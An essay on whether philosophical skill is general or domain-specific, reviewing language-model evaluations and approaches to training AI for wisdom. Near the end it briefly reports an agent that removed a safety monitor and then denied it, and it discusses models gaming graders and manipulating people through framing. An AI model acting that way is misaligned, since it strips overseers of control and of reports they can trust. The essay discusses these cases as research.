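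First-year students who have not yet studied philosophy would make a good main sample. They vary more in ability than professional philosophers do, and are less likely to have seen the problems before. A page of explanation could introduce the terms used in each problem. With 500 students, an observed correlation of 0.30 would have a margin of error of about 0.08. Testing a separate group of specialists could show whether years of work in one branch of philosophy improve reasoning in the others.

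Grading would be the hardest part. A grader who favors taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem may be too generous to students who agree, so at least one grader from each side should mark every answer. No grader should mark two answers from the same student, because a good impression from the first could raise the mark for the second and make competence look more general than it is.

Inconsistent grading has the opposite effect. The reliability of a mark is the share of its variance that isn't due to random error, and the correlation that researchers observe is:

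true correlation × √(reliability of first mark × reliability of second mark)

If both measures have a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.60 will appear as 0.30. The researchers would therefore have to measure how far graders agree before treating low correlations as support for the bundle view. With 500 students and two graders per answer, there would be 24,000 answers to mark, which would take 4,000 hours at ten minutes each. Giving each student a random third of the problems would reduce the work considerably but make the correlations less precise.

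If the general-capacity view is right, people's scores on two ethics problems should correlate no more strongly with each other than with their scores on an epistemology problem. On the subfield view, the ethics scores should correlate well with each other but not with the epistemology scores. On the bundle view, all correlations should be low except those between problems that share concepts.

The students should also take tests of intelligence, vocabulary and writing, and solve some unfamiliar problems in biology and history. If students' scores in different branches of philosophy were still substantially correlated after adjusting for these results, the branches would draw on something in common that is more specific to philosophy than the everyday abilities Williamson describes.

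The first round of tests still could not distinguish a single ability from Thomson's many small skills or from abilities that help each other grow. To tell these apart, the researchers would have to randomly assign some students to an ethics course and test everyone again on new problems from all four branches. They should repeat the tests a year or two later, because if abilities help each other grow, the benefits outside ethics could take that long to appear.

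## What tests of language models show

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, are much easier to study than students. Testing 500 students on several branches of philosophy would take thousands of hours of grading, and retesting them after a course would take years. Researchers can give dozens of models the same problems in a day. Developers can also train one copy of a model on mathematics and another on something else, a controlled comparison that universities rarely allow.

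### Rating critiques instead of conclusions

Conceptual questions have no answer key, so researchers can't score a model by counting its correct answers. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) instead tests how well models judge objections, because people who disagree about a conclusion can often agree about whether an objection to it is any good. Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism and Bob objects that it runs into trouble when the amount of happiness is infinite. Utilitarians and their opponents can both see that the objection is sensible, but that it would matter little if Alice had said she was talking only about finite cases.

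The dataset contains 951 critiques of 442 texts, each defending a position on a topic such as decision theory, ethics, philosophy of mind, politics or AI safety. Language models wrote about half of the critiques. Emery Cooper rated almost all of them, and five other people rated some. They scored each critique from 0 to 1 on seven scales:

- *Centrality*: how badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false
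- *Strength*: how far the critique refutes those claims
- *Correctness*: how much of what the critique says is true
- *Clarity*: how well a careful reader can pin down its meaning
- *Dead weight*: how much of it adds nothing to the argument
- *Single issue*: whether it sticks to one problem
- *Overall*: how good it is, all things considered

The overall rating starts from the product of centrality and strength, which measures how much of the position the critique undermines. Suppose someone argues that a conclusion follows if either of two independent claims is true, and each claim has a 50% chance of being true. The conclusion then has a 75% chance. Refuting one claim completely would lower this to 50%, a reduction of one third, so a critique of that claim has a centrality of about 0.33. If the critique only halves the claim's probability, its strength is 0.5 and the product is about 0.17.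 Raters then adjust for factors such as insight, errors and padding.

The test covers only one part of philosophical competence, the evaluation of arguments. A model could do well on it even if it never produced a good objection of its own.

### An "ought" in the wrong premise

One of the positions claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely descriptive premises, which many philosophers consider impossible:

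1. One of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

One critique in the dataset makes a decisive-sounding but mistaken objection, that the first premise already contains an "ought". The premise only reports what Dahlia believes, and even someone who thinks there are no moral truths could accept it. Three raters gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. They gave scores between 0.95 and 1 to a better critique, which identifies the second premise as the problem because it implies that people ought to do whatever Dahlia thinks they ought to do.

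Claude Opus 4, a model from the AI company Anthropic, gave the bad critique 0.9. Its answer correctly described the first premise as a statement about a belief, but then said that the content of the belief covertly introduces a moral claim. Cooper and colleagues regard this as a typical failure, in which a model reaches the wrong conclusion without much reasoning. They found that methods such as including worked examples in the prompt made models reason more thoroughly, which prevented some of these failures but not all.

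The bad critique resembles the standard reply to arguments of this type, so the model may have recognised the pattern and not examined the argument further. But the distinction it missed, between making a claim and reporting that someone believes it, is useful in every branch of philosophy. Further tests could show whether models that miss it in ethics also miss it in epistemology.

### How closely the raters agreed

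Disagreement between a model and a human rater means little if human raters disagree just as much with each other. To check this, Cooper and three colleagues each rated the same 52 critiques, then spent seven or eight hours discussing their differences. The measure of disagreement was a weighted average of the gaps on the different scales. The raters' first scores were between 0.08 and 0.13 away from the group's final average, and their final scores were between 0.06 and 0.07 away. OpenAI's GPT-5, the best model in the study, was 0.17 away.

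This comparison favors the human raters, because each rater's own scores counted toward the final average. A fairer comparison uses the 209 critiques that both Cooper and Caspar Oesterheld rated. Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.14, and GPT-5's differed by 0.21. So as of mid-2025, the best model was somewhat worse than a second expert at judging arguments.

Most large disagreements between raters came from reading a text differently, and discussion usually resolved them. Raters who disagreed about whether a critique's conclusion was true could still agree on how strong the critique was. Three large disagreements remained, including one about a critique of the position that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only interference by other people can take away someone's freedom. The critique was that it is odd to call a person unfree to walk around if their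 government removed their legs at birth, but not if they were born without legs. Four raters gave this critique 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78.

That dispute was over a case judgment. Rating arguments reduces the influence of such judgments but doesn't remove it. Cooper and her colleagues accept that a different group of raters might have agreed less.

### Scores that follow general ability

Cooper and her colleagues ranked the models using pairs of critiques of the same position. If a model puts the two critiques in the same order as Cooper did, its loss is zero. If it reverses them, its loss is the difference between her ratings, so preferring a critique she rated 0.2 to one she rated 0.9 gives a loss of 0.7. For a tie, the loss is half the difference. The table shows the average loss over 856 pairs for some of the 42 models.

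| Model | Average loss |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 |
| o3-pro | 0.083 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.148 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.158 |
| Random ratings | 0.173 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.173 |

Random ratings put about half of the pairs in the wrong order, so the average gap between Cooper's two ratings must be about 0.35. GPT-5's loss is therefore equivalent to getting about 23% of the pairs wrong, with larger gaps counting for more. The margin of error is about 0.02 for each model, which is too wide to rank models with similar losses.

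Newer models generally beat older ones from the same company, and larger models beat smaller ones, much as they do on tests of other subjects. Cooper and her colleagues had not assumed this would happen, because companies train models to please users and avoid harm, and either kind of training might have made the better models less willing to question a popular idea.

If people who were better at everything else were also better at judging philosophical arguments, we would take that as evidence of a general capacity, probably one that isn't specific to philosophy. The same reasoning applies to language models, with some reservations.

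The most important limitation is that Cooper and her colleagues report a single loss for all the topics combined, not separate results for decision theory, ethics and the rest, so a model with a good score might still be poor at one of them. They did tag critiques by topic, so they could calculate a loss for each topic and see whether the same models do best in all of them. The results would be noisy, because only 255 positions had critiques to compare.

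Models could also have earned part of their scores without understanding the arguments. The model-written critiques in the dataset are mostly weak, while the long critiques written by the researchers are almost always strong. A model could therefore rank many pairs correctly by recognising the researchers' prose style, and a more capable model would presumably recognise it better.

### Longer reasoning and training on checkable answers

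Many recent models can "think", meaning they write a long passage of reasoning before they answer. Developers train them to do this largely on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. If the habits they learn this way are useful for reasoning in general, thinking should also help them judge philosophical arguments.

Cooper and her colleagues compared ten pairs of models that were the same, or nearly the same, except that only one model in each pair used thinking. Thinking reduced the loss in six pairs, increased it in three and made no difference in one. The average improvement was only about 0.001. The researchers' best guess is that training on mathematics and coding doesn't carry over to conceptual questions.

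The guess is plausible, but the comparison is a weak test of it. Every model was prompted to think step by step, so even the models without thinking wrote out some reasoning before giving a rating, and the experiment compared longer reasoning with shorter reasoning. OpenAI's o1 and o3, which always think before they answer, had losses of 0.122 and 0.094, compared with 0.146 for the earlier GPT-4o. These models may differ in other ways too, but the figures are consistent with some benefit from the training.

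Changing only the training is more informative. Huan and colleagues did this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025). They first examined more than twenty publicly available models trained to reason, and found that most of those that had become good at mathematics had not improved much on other tasks. They then trained copies of a single model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone. Some copies learned to imitate written solutions. Others tried to solve the problems themselves and were rewarded for correct answers. The copies that learned by imitation often became worse at other tasks, while those that learned from rewards also improved outside mathematics.

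So what a model learns from mathematics seems to depend on how it learns. The reward method carried over best to other tasks, but Cooper and her colleagues suspect that it does not carry over to philosophy. Both can be true, because the other tasks in the experiment included coding, science questions and planning, which mostly have checkable answers. Judging whether a critique of utilitarianism succeeds may be too different from mathematics to benefit from the same training.

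The same design could test the three views of philosophical competence directly. Researchers could train one copy of a model to rate critiques in ethics, then test it on ethical problems left out of the training, on epistemology and on decision theory. Each view implies the same results for this copy as for the student who has taken only ethics courses.

The researchers would have to rule out one trivial kind of transfer. Human raters gave the critiques an average overall score of just over 0.3. Cooper and her colleagues found that most models had larger squared errors than they would have had by giving every critique that average. A copy trained on ethics could therefore improve in decision theory merely by learning that most critiques are bad. Scoring models only on how they rank the critiques would avoid this.

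### A general factor that may be size

Researchers have applied the methods of intelligence research to language models, treating each model as a person and each benchmark (a standard set of test questions) as a test. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so a single general factor accounts for much of the variation in scores.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that this factor is largely a stand-in for model size. Models differ enormously in their number of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and larger models do better at almost everything. If scores in ethics and decision theory each correlate at 0.9 with size and have nothing else in common, they will correlate with each other at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Similarly, primary school children with bigger feet know more words because both feet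 and vocabulary grow with age.

Kearns built an alternative statistical model in which a language model's size influences several capabilities, and these capabilities determine its scores, allowing for measurement error. On a large set of published results, this alternative fitted better than the usual factor model after he accounted for its complexity, and the dominant factor disappeared. It also predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than a method based on the trends linking size to performance.

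Comparing models of the same size, like comparing children of the same age, would be a better way to look for a shared ability. But size might matter because it gives a model such an ability, and adjusting for size would then remove what researchers were looking for. Larger models might instead have room for more separate skills and facts. Either explanation could produce the same correlations.

The models in these studies are also less independent of each other than people are. The 42 models that Cooper and her colleagues ranked came from only six companies, and companies reuse methods and data from one model to the next. A pattern shared by five models from one company is therefore weaker evidence than the same pattern in five unrelated students.

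Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, object to the idea that a single intelligence explains benchmark scores. They compared how models ranked on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, with how the same models ranked on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. The rankings were quite different. But voters may prefer a friendly or well-organised answer to a better-reasoned one, so this is not strong evidence against a shared reasoning ability.

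Dhar and colleagues propose to measure how general a system is by how well it performs across a wide range of tasks, without assuming that any one ability explains its success. An average is not enough, because two systems can have the same average although one fails only on the hardest tasks and the other also fails on easy ones. They count the first as more general. Claude Opus 4 looks a little like the second, since it ranks near the top overall but misjudges Aunt Dahlia's beliefs.

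Someone who wants a useful system may need to know only this. But a model with a hundred unrelated skills would count as general by their standard, so meeting it doesn't show whether work on one philosophical problem helps with another.

### Ethics and the format of an answer

Researchers have tested language models more on ethics than on any other branch of philosophy, and their results disagree. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, took arguments from encyclopedia articles on ethical theories and removed either the conclusion or the premises. In one example, about the Experience Machine, the premises include that refusing the machine would be irrational if only pleasure and pain mattered, and that refusing it is not irrational. The model has to recover the conclusion that pleasure isn't the only thing of value in itself.

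F1, the measure used to score answers, combines the share of a model's claims that are right with the share of the right claims that it finds. A model that lists four possible conclusions, one of which is the right one, gets 25% on the first and 100% on the second, for an F1 of 0.4. Twelve models scored between 0.39 and 0.51, and every model recovered premises better than conclusions.

Kierans and colleagues read through one model's reasoning and found that its low scores came partly from how it presented its answers. It listed too many conclusions, or split one correct claim into two halves that the automatic grader rejected. When they told models how many premises to list, Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 0.51 to 0.66 on questions about premises, and Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 0.49 to 0.67. The five models in this follow-up scored within 0.035 of each other when each used the format that suited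 it best. When they all used the same format, GPT-5.1 still led by about 0.09, nearly all of it from questions about conclusions.

A test's format could create a misleading general factor. A model that happens to answer in the expected form will score higher in ethics, epistemology and decision theory, even if it is no more skilled at any of them. Researchers who want to know whether philosophical skill is general should therefore vary the format as well as the subject.

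*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) reports that models match or exceed human experts at identifying the morally relevant facts of a case and weighing moral considerations. Models had shown limited ability at this kind of reasoning on MoReBench, an earlier benchmark. The 2026 paper also reports that even some smaller models do well when researchers use better methods to elicit their answers, which agrees with what Kierans and colleagues found about format.

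The philosopher Seth Lazar thinks that current models are probably better at moral reasoning than the average person. He recalls that until about the middle of 2022, the idea that an AI system might be any good at it was fanciful. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, he says that models clearly pick up some deep moral understanding just from learning to predict internet text. He also believes that the standards of good reasoning are similar across domains such as law and morality.

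If models acquired moral reasoning as a by-product of learning to predict text of every kind, it may depend on abilities they also use for other subjects. But that text includes a huge amount of moral discussion, so they may have learned ethics separately during the same training. Lazar also notes that models that can discuss ethics with sophistication still tend to uphold a rule that a user wants to get round, even if the rule is absurd or unjust. He distinguishes understanding reasons from acting on them, and a system might be much better at the first than the second.

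### Legal philosophy

Judges applying the same laws can reach different verdicts because they disagree on questions such as whether to follow a law's words or its purpose. Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, tested whether models can recognise and use views on these questions. Three annotators with legal training read 220 opinions by US Supreme Court justices and classified each one on fourteen such questions. Any two annotators gave the same answer 69% of the time.

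Leading models agreed with the annotators nearly as often as the annotators agreed with each other. Models agreed most with the annotators on the same five questions where the annotators agreed most with each other. When the annotators were divided, models more often answered that it was hard to say, which suggests that their confidence was somewhat calibrated.

The models then had to predict a judge's answer to the main legal question in a case from a profile of the judge's views, without the judge's name. Each case appeared twice, once with a judge from the majority and once with a dissenting judge, so a model without the profile would be right exactly half the time. With the profile, ten models averaged 62%. Gemini 3.7 Flash did best at 71%, ahead of Claude Opus 5 at 65% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 62%, and the weakest model scored 52%. Each model made 220 predictions, so gaps of a few points could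 be due to chance, but the gap between the best and worst models is too large for that.

The ranking is a little surprising, since Google's Flash models are its smaller and faster ones. On the dataset of critiques, larger models usually did better. But predicting how a judge will vote is quite different from evaluating an argument. Someone can know that a judge favours the literal text without being able to say whether that is a good way to interpret laws.

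The models' memory of cases also complicates the results. Without a profile, they gave the Court's actual answer 91% of the time, compared with 57% if they had always given the more common answer. They had evidently learned the outcomes of many of the cases. Zheng and colleagues withheld the judges' names so that models would have to use the profile, but they acknowledge that knowledge of particular cases is hard to separate from an understanding of legal philosophy.

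### Explaining an advance and predicting it

Skill at one task does not guarantee skill at another, even within a single subject. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, turned 4,760 scientific advances into questions and asked six models about events that happened after their training data ended. The newest model was GPT-5.4.

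| Task | GPT-5.4 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Choose which of four approaches will lead to an advance | 79% correct | 25% by guessing |
| Say whether a described advance will happen by a certain date | 49% correct | 50% by guessing, 57% by always saying no |
| Propose a method for achieving the advance | 5.0 out of 10 | not given |

One question was whether researchers would find a drug that strengthens opioid painkillers in mice without increasing their effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 rated such a specific result unlikely, but researchers found such a drug. Its predicted dates were also nine and a half months too late on average. Letting models search for information from before the cutoff helped, but didn't remove the problem.

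In tests of scientific forecasting, language models that were good at one kind of question were no better than chance at another. LLaMA 3.3, an older model, came last at choosing approaches and first at predicting dates, although it may have done well on dates only because it tends to guess early ones. A single general ability would not normally produce such a pattern. Philosophers don't usually forecast experiments, but they do need to know how confident to be, as forecasters do.

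Part of the difference may come from the questions rather than the models. Perhaps nobody can predict whether a particular experiment on mice will succeed, in which case even the best scientists would score near chance. Wu and colleagues would need to ask scientists the same questions to find out.

### Judging arguments and writing philosophy

Most of these tests give models an argument, a case or a list of options, but philosophers also have to come up with their own. David Strohmaier, a Cambridge philosopher and computer scientist, wrote in October 2026 that there were still no well-documented examples of AI systems solving philosophical problems, and that models tend to dwell on minor technical points. Strohmaier is still optimistic in *AI for Philosophy* (2026), because problems in different areas of philosophy depend on each other. A question in metaphysics may depend on the meaning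 of a word or on what we can know, and a system that has read widely in all of these areas can bring in results from debates that a specialist would miss.

If Strohmaier is right, broad knowledge is valuable even on the bundle view, because a person with many separate skills could use several on one problem. He also expects the earliest successes in decision theory, formal epistemology and parts of metaphysics where systems can use software to construct and verify counterexamples. This division doesn't follow the branches of philosophy. For a model, formal epistemology might have more in common with decision theory than with judging whether someone has knowledge in a Gettier case.

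The first AI Philosophy Competition may provide evidence about invention. Entrants could submit up to three essays on any philosophical topic by the end of October 2026. AI systems had to do most of the writing, though people could guide them, and entrants had to explain their method. The judges include David Chalmers and other well-known philosophers, and the organisers expect to announce the results at the end of January 2027. An excellent winning essay would show that AI can do good philosophy on at least one topic. But entrants chose their topics and presumably submitted their best work, so the results won't show whether a system that wrote well about population ethics would do as well on Newcomb's problem.

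Judges of philosophical writing may also change their standards over time. Meng, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?*, followed philosophy scholars' attitudes to AI for three years. The 16 participants assessed answers without knowing who or what had written them. Weinberg (2026), in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, reports that as the scholars came to recognise the formal competence of AI, they became stricter about what they counted as truly philosophical thinking. They may have unfairly raised their standards as AI improved, or they may have learned from fluent but empty answers that fluency is not what matters. In either case, a model's grade from the third year would not be comparable with one from the first.

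### Why people may be different

Language models are trained on much of what people have written about philosophy, so none is like a student who has studied only ethics. If a model handles both the Gettier problem and population ethics well, it may have one ability that it uses for both, or it may have been trained on thousands of pages about each. People also learn from reading, but nobody has read so much that reading is the obvious explanation for their success in every branch of philosophy.

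In the experiment on moral arguments, Kierans and colleagues removed the encyclopedia passage and left only the premises. Most models recovered the conclusion about as well as before, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did considerably better. The arguments were famous, so the models could apparently complete them from memory. A person who had never seen the Experience Machine argument would have had to work out its conclusion.

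This makes good performance across many problems weaker evidence of a general capacity in models than in people. But uneven performance is stronger evidence of separate skills in models. A student who is good at ethics but bad at decision theory may not have studied decision theory. A model has usually been trained on a great deal of text about both, so lack of exposure would be a less likely explanation if it were much worse at one of them.

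To put a model in the student's position, researchers could train it on text that contains no decision theory, explain Newcomb's problem to it, and see how far it gets. They would have trouble deciding what to remove, because the difference between causing an outcome and being evidence of it also comes up in medicine, statistics and everyday discussions of whether vitamins work. A model that learned the difference from those sources would already have the most important idea it needed.

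## Training AI on concrete problems or for general wisdom

Developers who want a model to be good at philosophy could train it on concrete problems, such as Newcomb's problem, or try to give it the general qualities that people call wisdom. It seems that they should aim for wisdom if philosophical competence is one general capacity, since that would train the capacity directly, and train one problem at a time if competence is a bundle of separate skills.

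If philosophical competence is general, practice on a few concrete problems should improve performance on the rest, just as running makes people fitter for climbing stairs and playing tennis. Concrete problems would then be a good way to train it, and AI would not need separate training in general wisdom.

### Three kinds of problem out of twelve

Suppose that philosophy consists of 12 kinds of problem. Developers train a model on three of them, and its score on each of the three rises by 20 points. If a share *t* of this gain transfers to each of the other nine kinds, the average gain is:

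(3 × 20 + 9 × 20 × *t*) / 12

| Share of the gain that transfers | Gain on each of the other nine kinds | Average gain over all 12 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20 | 20 |
| Half | 10 | 12.5 |
| A twentieth | 1 | 5.75 |
| None | 0 | 5 |

If half the gain transfers, the nine kinds of problem the developers ignored account for 90 of the 150 points gained. If only a twentieth transfers, they account for 9 of 69, and the developers would have to train the model on all 12 kinds to get an average gain of 20 points. That would take four times as much work, and developers can't train a model on kinds of problem that nobody has thought of yet.

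Suppose the same effort spent on exercises in wisdom would raise every score by 8 points. The developers should prefer these exercises if a twentieth of the gain from concrete problems transfers, but not if half does. So the case for training wisdom is strongest when concrete practice transfers badly, contrary to the tempting inference. Such exercises could exist only if some part of competence, perhaps knowing how confident to be, were general even though the rest was not.

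If the subfield view is right, the choice of problems matters too. Suppose the 12 kinds fall into four branches of three, and half the gain from training on one kind transfers to the others in its branch but none transfers to other branches. Training on all three kinds of ethics problem then gives an average gain of 5 points, while training on one kind from each of three branches gives 10. On the other two views, spreading the problems across branches makes no difference in this simple example. Developers who don't know which view is right should therefore take problems from as many branches as possible.

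### Which problems to test

The score on the three trained kinds of problem rises by 20 points in every row of the table, so developers can't use it to work out which row describes their model. They have to test the model on kinds of problem that they left out of its training. A gain of 10 points there would suggest that the model has also improved on problems they haven't tested, while a gain of 1 point would suggest that it may have improved little on them.

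People who want to rely on a model face a similar difficulty. Suppose it reasons badly about two of the 12 kinds, and the testers don't know which two. If they test three kinds at random, they will miss both 55% of the time, compared with 23% if they test six and about 5% if they test nine. On the general-capacity view, such a model would be unusual, because whatever made it bad at two kinds would also lower its scores on the others, so a few varied tests might be enough. On the bundle view, good results on eleven kinds are almost no evidence about the twelfth.

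*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) uses 747 human-written critiques from a version of the rated-arguments dataset to compare how well models judge arguments before and after character training. The same comparison could show whether training for wisdom, or on ethics problems alone, makes a model a better judge of arguments in general.

### Expert ratings and a ladder of graders

Cooper and colleagues built their dataset because they want models to get better at conceptual questions in particular. Training on such ratings relies on transfer, because experts can't rate enough arguments to cover philosophy. Rating a short critique takes an expert 5 to 15 minutes, so at ten minutes each, the 1,458 ratings represent about 240 hours of skilled work. The researchers tried to use this time well by generating many critiques with language models and selecting from those on which their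 best automatic judges disagreed. Epistemology is not one of the dataset's main topics, so training on the dataset would help with the Gettier problem only if skill carried over from other branches of philosophy.

Bentham's Bulldog proposes a way to get more grading than human experts can supply. Philosophers first grade models on how well they reason, and developers modify the models to do better. Since people can recognise better philosophy than they can write, this should produce a model somewhat better at philosophy than most philosophers. That model then grades the next generation of models, and each generation grades the one after it. Graders at every stage should reward skill rather than agreement with their own opinions, although a sufficiently absurd conclusion is evidence that the reasoning went wrong.

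The ladder would be much easier to build if philosophical competence were one general capacity. Philosophers could grade answers to a few kinds of problem and expect the model to improve on the rest, and a model that was good at one kind of philosophy could grade other kinds well. If competence is a bundle of separate skills, each kind of problem needs its own ladder, starting with philosophers who are good at that kind.

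At some point graders may no longer recognise work that is better than their own, though Bentham's Bulldog would find it a bit surprising if a pattern that holds in many fields stopped so abruptly. A more serious worry is that skill may not lead to the truth. Perhaps the ideal Kantian is as good a philosopher as the ideal utilitarian, in which case different courses of training could lead to different conclusions. The reply is that people already know some philosophical truths that can be denied without contradiction, so philosophy must involve more than formal skill, and whatever gave people this knowledge may also work for AI.

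Developers could also build several ladders and trust only the conclusions they all reach. But models learn from much the same text, so they may all repeat a mistake they learned from it.

### Choosing a way of reasoning on checkable questions

The ladder depends on human judgment for its first step. Bentham's Bulldog also describes a plan by Carl Shulman that depends on it less, and considers this plan arguably the most promising:

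1. Developers train several superintelligent systems, meaning systems far more capable than people, to follow different "epistemic constitutions". These are broad approaches to forming beliefs. One might give a lot of weight to intuitions about particular cases, and another to the simplicity of theories.
2. The developers compare the systems on questions with checkable answers, in subjects such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting.
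3. They put philosophical questions to the systems that did best and trust the answers.

This plan assumes that the best way to reason about chemistry is also the best way to reason about population ethics, which is a broader claim than the general-capacity view. Williamson's belief that philosophy is continuous with the sciences somewhat supports this assumption. Dai's doubts about whether the same methods work equally well in both count against it.

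Even if good reasoning is much the same everywhere, developers may not be able to use checkable questions to tell apart the constitutions that matter. Two systems might differ only in how far they trust verdicts on moral cases. One rejects average utilitarianism because of the population in agony, while the other keeps the theory because it is simple. They would do equally well in chemistry, where moral verdicts never come up, so the second step would give developers no reason to prefer either system.

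Bentham's Bulldog raises the related objection that it may be impossible to reach the right moral view without the right starting intuitions. One reply is that superintelligent systems would lack common human biases, such as neglecting the size of a problem because it is hard to picture. Another is that developers could combine the opinions of several of the best systems. These replies work for errors that also affect answers to checkable questions, but they do little about differences in intuition that show up only in ethics.

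A participant in an online discussion about AI strategy suggested a more modest approach that wouldn't have to wait for superintelligence. Some questions have factual answers that nobody can check yet, such as whether an informed person would come to regard a future system's actions as terrible. Researchers could build small artificial versions of such questions, where they know the answer but the model has to reason its way to it, and keep the training methods that work best. The participant did not claim that a model selected this way would be reliable on questions with no factual answer.

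### Having an ability and using it

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith (2026) argues that philosophy matters to AI developers because it is how people decide what to do when they have to apply their concepts to unfamiliar cases. Advanced AI systems will face many such cases. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was not writing on its behalf, thinks manipulation is an especially dangerous example. People agree that brainwashing is manipulative but are much less sure about emotional rhetoric. A system that can predict exactly how each sentence will affect its listener will have to make far harder distinctions.

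Such a system also cannot always ask people what they think. It may be able to predict that they will approve of its plan if it describes the plan one way and object if it describes it another way. In that case, by choosing a description, it is also choosing how to influence them.

Carlsmith uses "human-like" philosophy to mean the kind that people would endorse on reflection. He leaves open whether it is also objectively correct. There may be no single right way to extend our moral practices to medical experiments on pigs, but people may still care that AI systems extend them in a way people recognise as their own. Teaching AI systems to do this could be more like bringing someone up in a culture than teaching them mathematics.

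If Carlsmith is right about that, developers have some reason to expect the bundle view to hold for AI. The right way to extend "honest" may depend on quirks of human psychology that are irrelevant to "manipulative", so a model could learn one concept well and still misapply the other. But he also expects training in other subjects to help. He recommends mathematics for logic, forecasting for calibration, and literature for sensitivity to language.

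Carlsmith says a model must have both the *ability* to do human-like philosophy and the *disposition* to do it when it matters. He expects sufficiently advanced systems to acquire the ability eventually without special effort, so he considers disposition the main challenge. A superintelligent system would know how people would extend their concept of manipulation to a new case, but it might not care.

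This distinction makes tests of transfer harder to interpret. If a hundred examples from ethics make a model better at epistemology, they may have taught it a general skill or prompted it to use an ability it already had. In the second case, a small problem set could still improve the model a lot, but the improvement would not show that learning in one branch of philosophy produces skill in another.

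A disposition can also fail to carry over from one task to another. A model may reason carefully about manipulation when an examiner asks about it but not think about it at all while selling insurance. Partly for this reason, developers should want the kind of training examples Carlsmith recommends, in which someone has to extend a principle to a new case while doing something else. Academic papers rarely contain such examples.

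### Judgment where instructions run out

OpenAI already relies on its models to extend values to new situations. In October 2026, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI explained that models have to understand human values so they can "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". The new version starts from five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

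Nobody can write an example for every situation, so this approach needs a great deal of transfer. A model that had learned what honesty requires in a medical conversation would have to work out what it requires in a negotiation between two companies, though the model wouldn't need to be able to solve Newcomb's problem.

OpenAI also limits how much depends on the model's own philosophy. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages from the new text in which the company warns against models that follow instructions only literally and models that privately decide what a person "really" wants. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that she may regret it, but the decision is hers. This is sensible, since a model with poor judgment does less harm when it leaves decisions to other people. It helps less with Carlsmith's problem, because the model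 still has to decide how to put the point to her.

Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers that several considerations already support, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. If the advice that helps people think for themselves is also the advice that pleases them in every example, a model could learn either to help or to please. Which one it learned would matter in new cases where the helpful advice is unwelcome. A few hard examples of this kind could therefore be more useful than many easy ones.

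*OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that OpenAI is exploring new ways to train models on the five core values in its Model Spec and plans to share the results later. The company admits that its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) adds that a week earlier OpenAI had described an agent that removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. Recognising what is wrong with that does not require a subtle theory of honesty. Carlsmith likewise thinks that people can recognise many of the most dangerous kinds of AI behaviour without sophisticated philosophy, and that better philosophical ability would not by itself prevent them.

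### Machines that monitor their own reasoning

*Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) is the most explicit proposal to train AI for wisdom. It describes wisdom as a set of abilities for handling problems that can't be solved by calculation, for instance because the values at stake can't be measured on a common scale or because nobody can list the possible outcomes.

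Johnson and colleagues distinguish two kinds of strategy. Object-level strategies suggest what to do, such as "trust your judgment" or "trust knowledgeable experts". Metacognitive strategies manage the object-level ones, especially when they conflict. In one of their examples, a world-class cardiologist realises that she doesn't understand a patient's symptoms. She consults a junior colleague who knows the patient's history better, considers whether his knowledge applies to this unusual case, and adopts his opinion. A student of population ethics faces a similar conflict when a simple theory gives a terrible result in one case and she has to decide whether to trust the theory or her own verdict.

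Their account combines the bundle view with the general-capacity view. They think good object-level rules often work in only one domain and that people mostly learn them from experience. But metacognition is useful in any context, and they suspect that evolution built much of it into the human brain. They call this division a starting point. If it is roughly right, developers could train self-monitoring as a general skill but would have to let models learn the rules for each domain separately. Grossmann's own research on wisdom is a reason for caution, because people who can step back from a friend's problem often fail to do so with their own.

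Rewarding answers that look wise might not teach a model to monitor itself wisely. A model could learn that graders like the sentence "I may be wrong" and add it to every answer, even to simple sums. Johnson and colleagues suggest training a model first to recognise when a situation calls for humility and only then to act humbly. Alternatively, developers could ask for both a strategy and an answer, and reward the model only when both are right. The researchers also consider the possibility that no amount of training would be enough for current language models, in which case developers would have to change how the models work, perhaps by adding a separate component that checks their reasoning.

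Whichever method developers choose, someone has to write a situation like Daphne's, decide that consulting the colleague is wise, and grade what the model does. So training for wisdom also consists of practice on concrete problems, and differs from other training mainly in what graders reward. On the same problem, such as whether to take one box or two in Newcomb's problem, they could reward a model for finding the flaw in an argument or for recognising that it doesn't know which argument is flawed.

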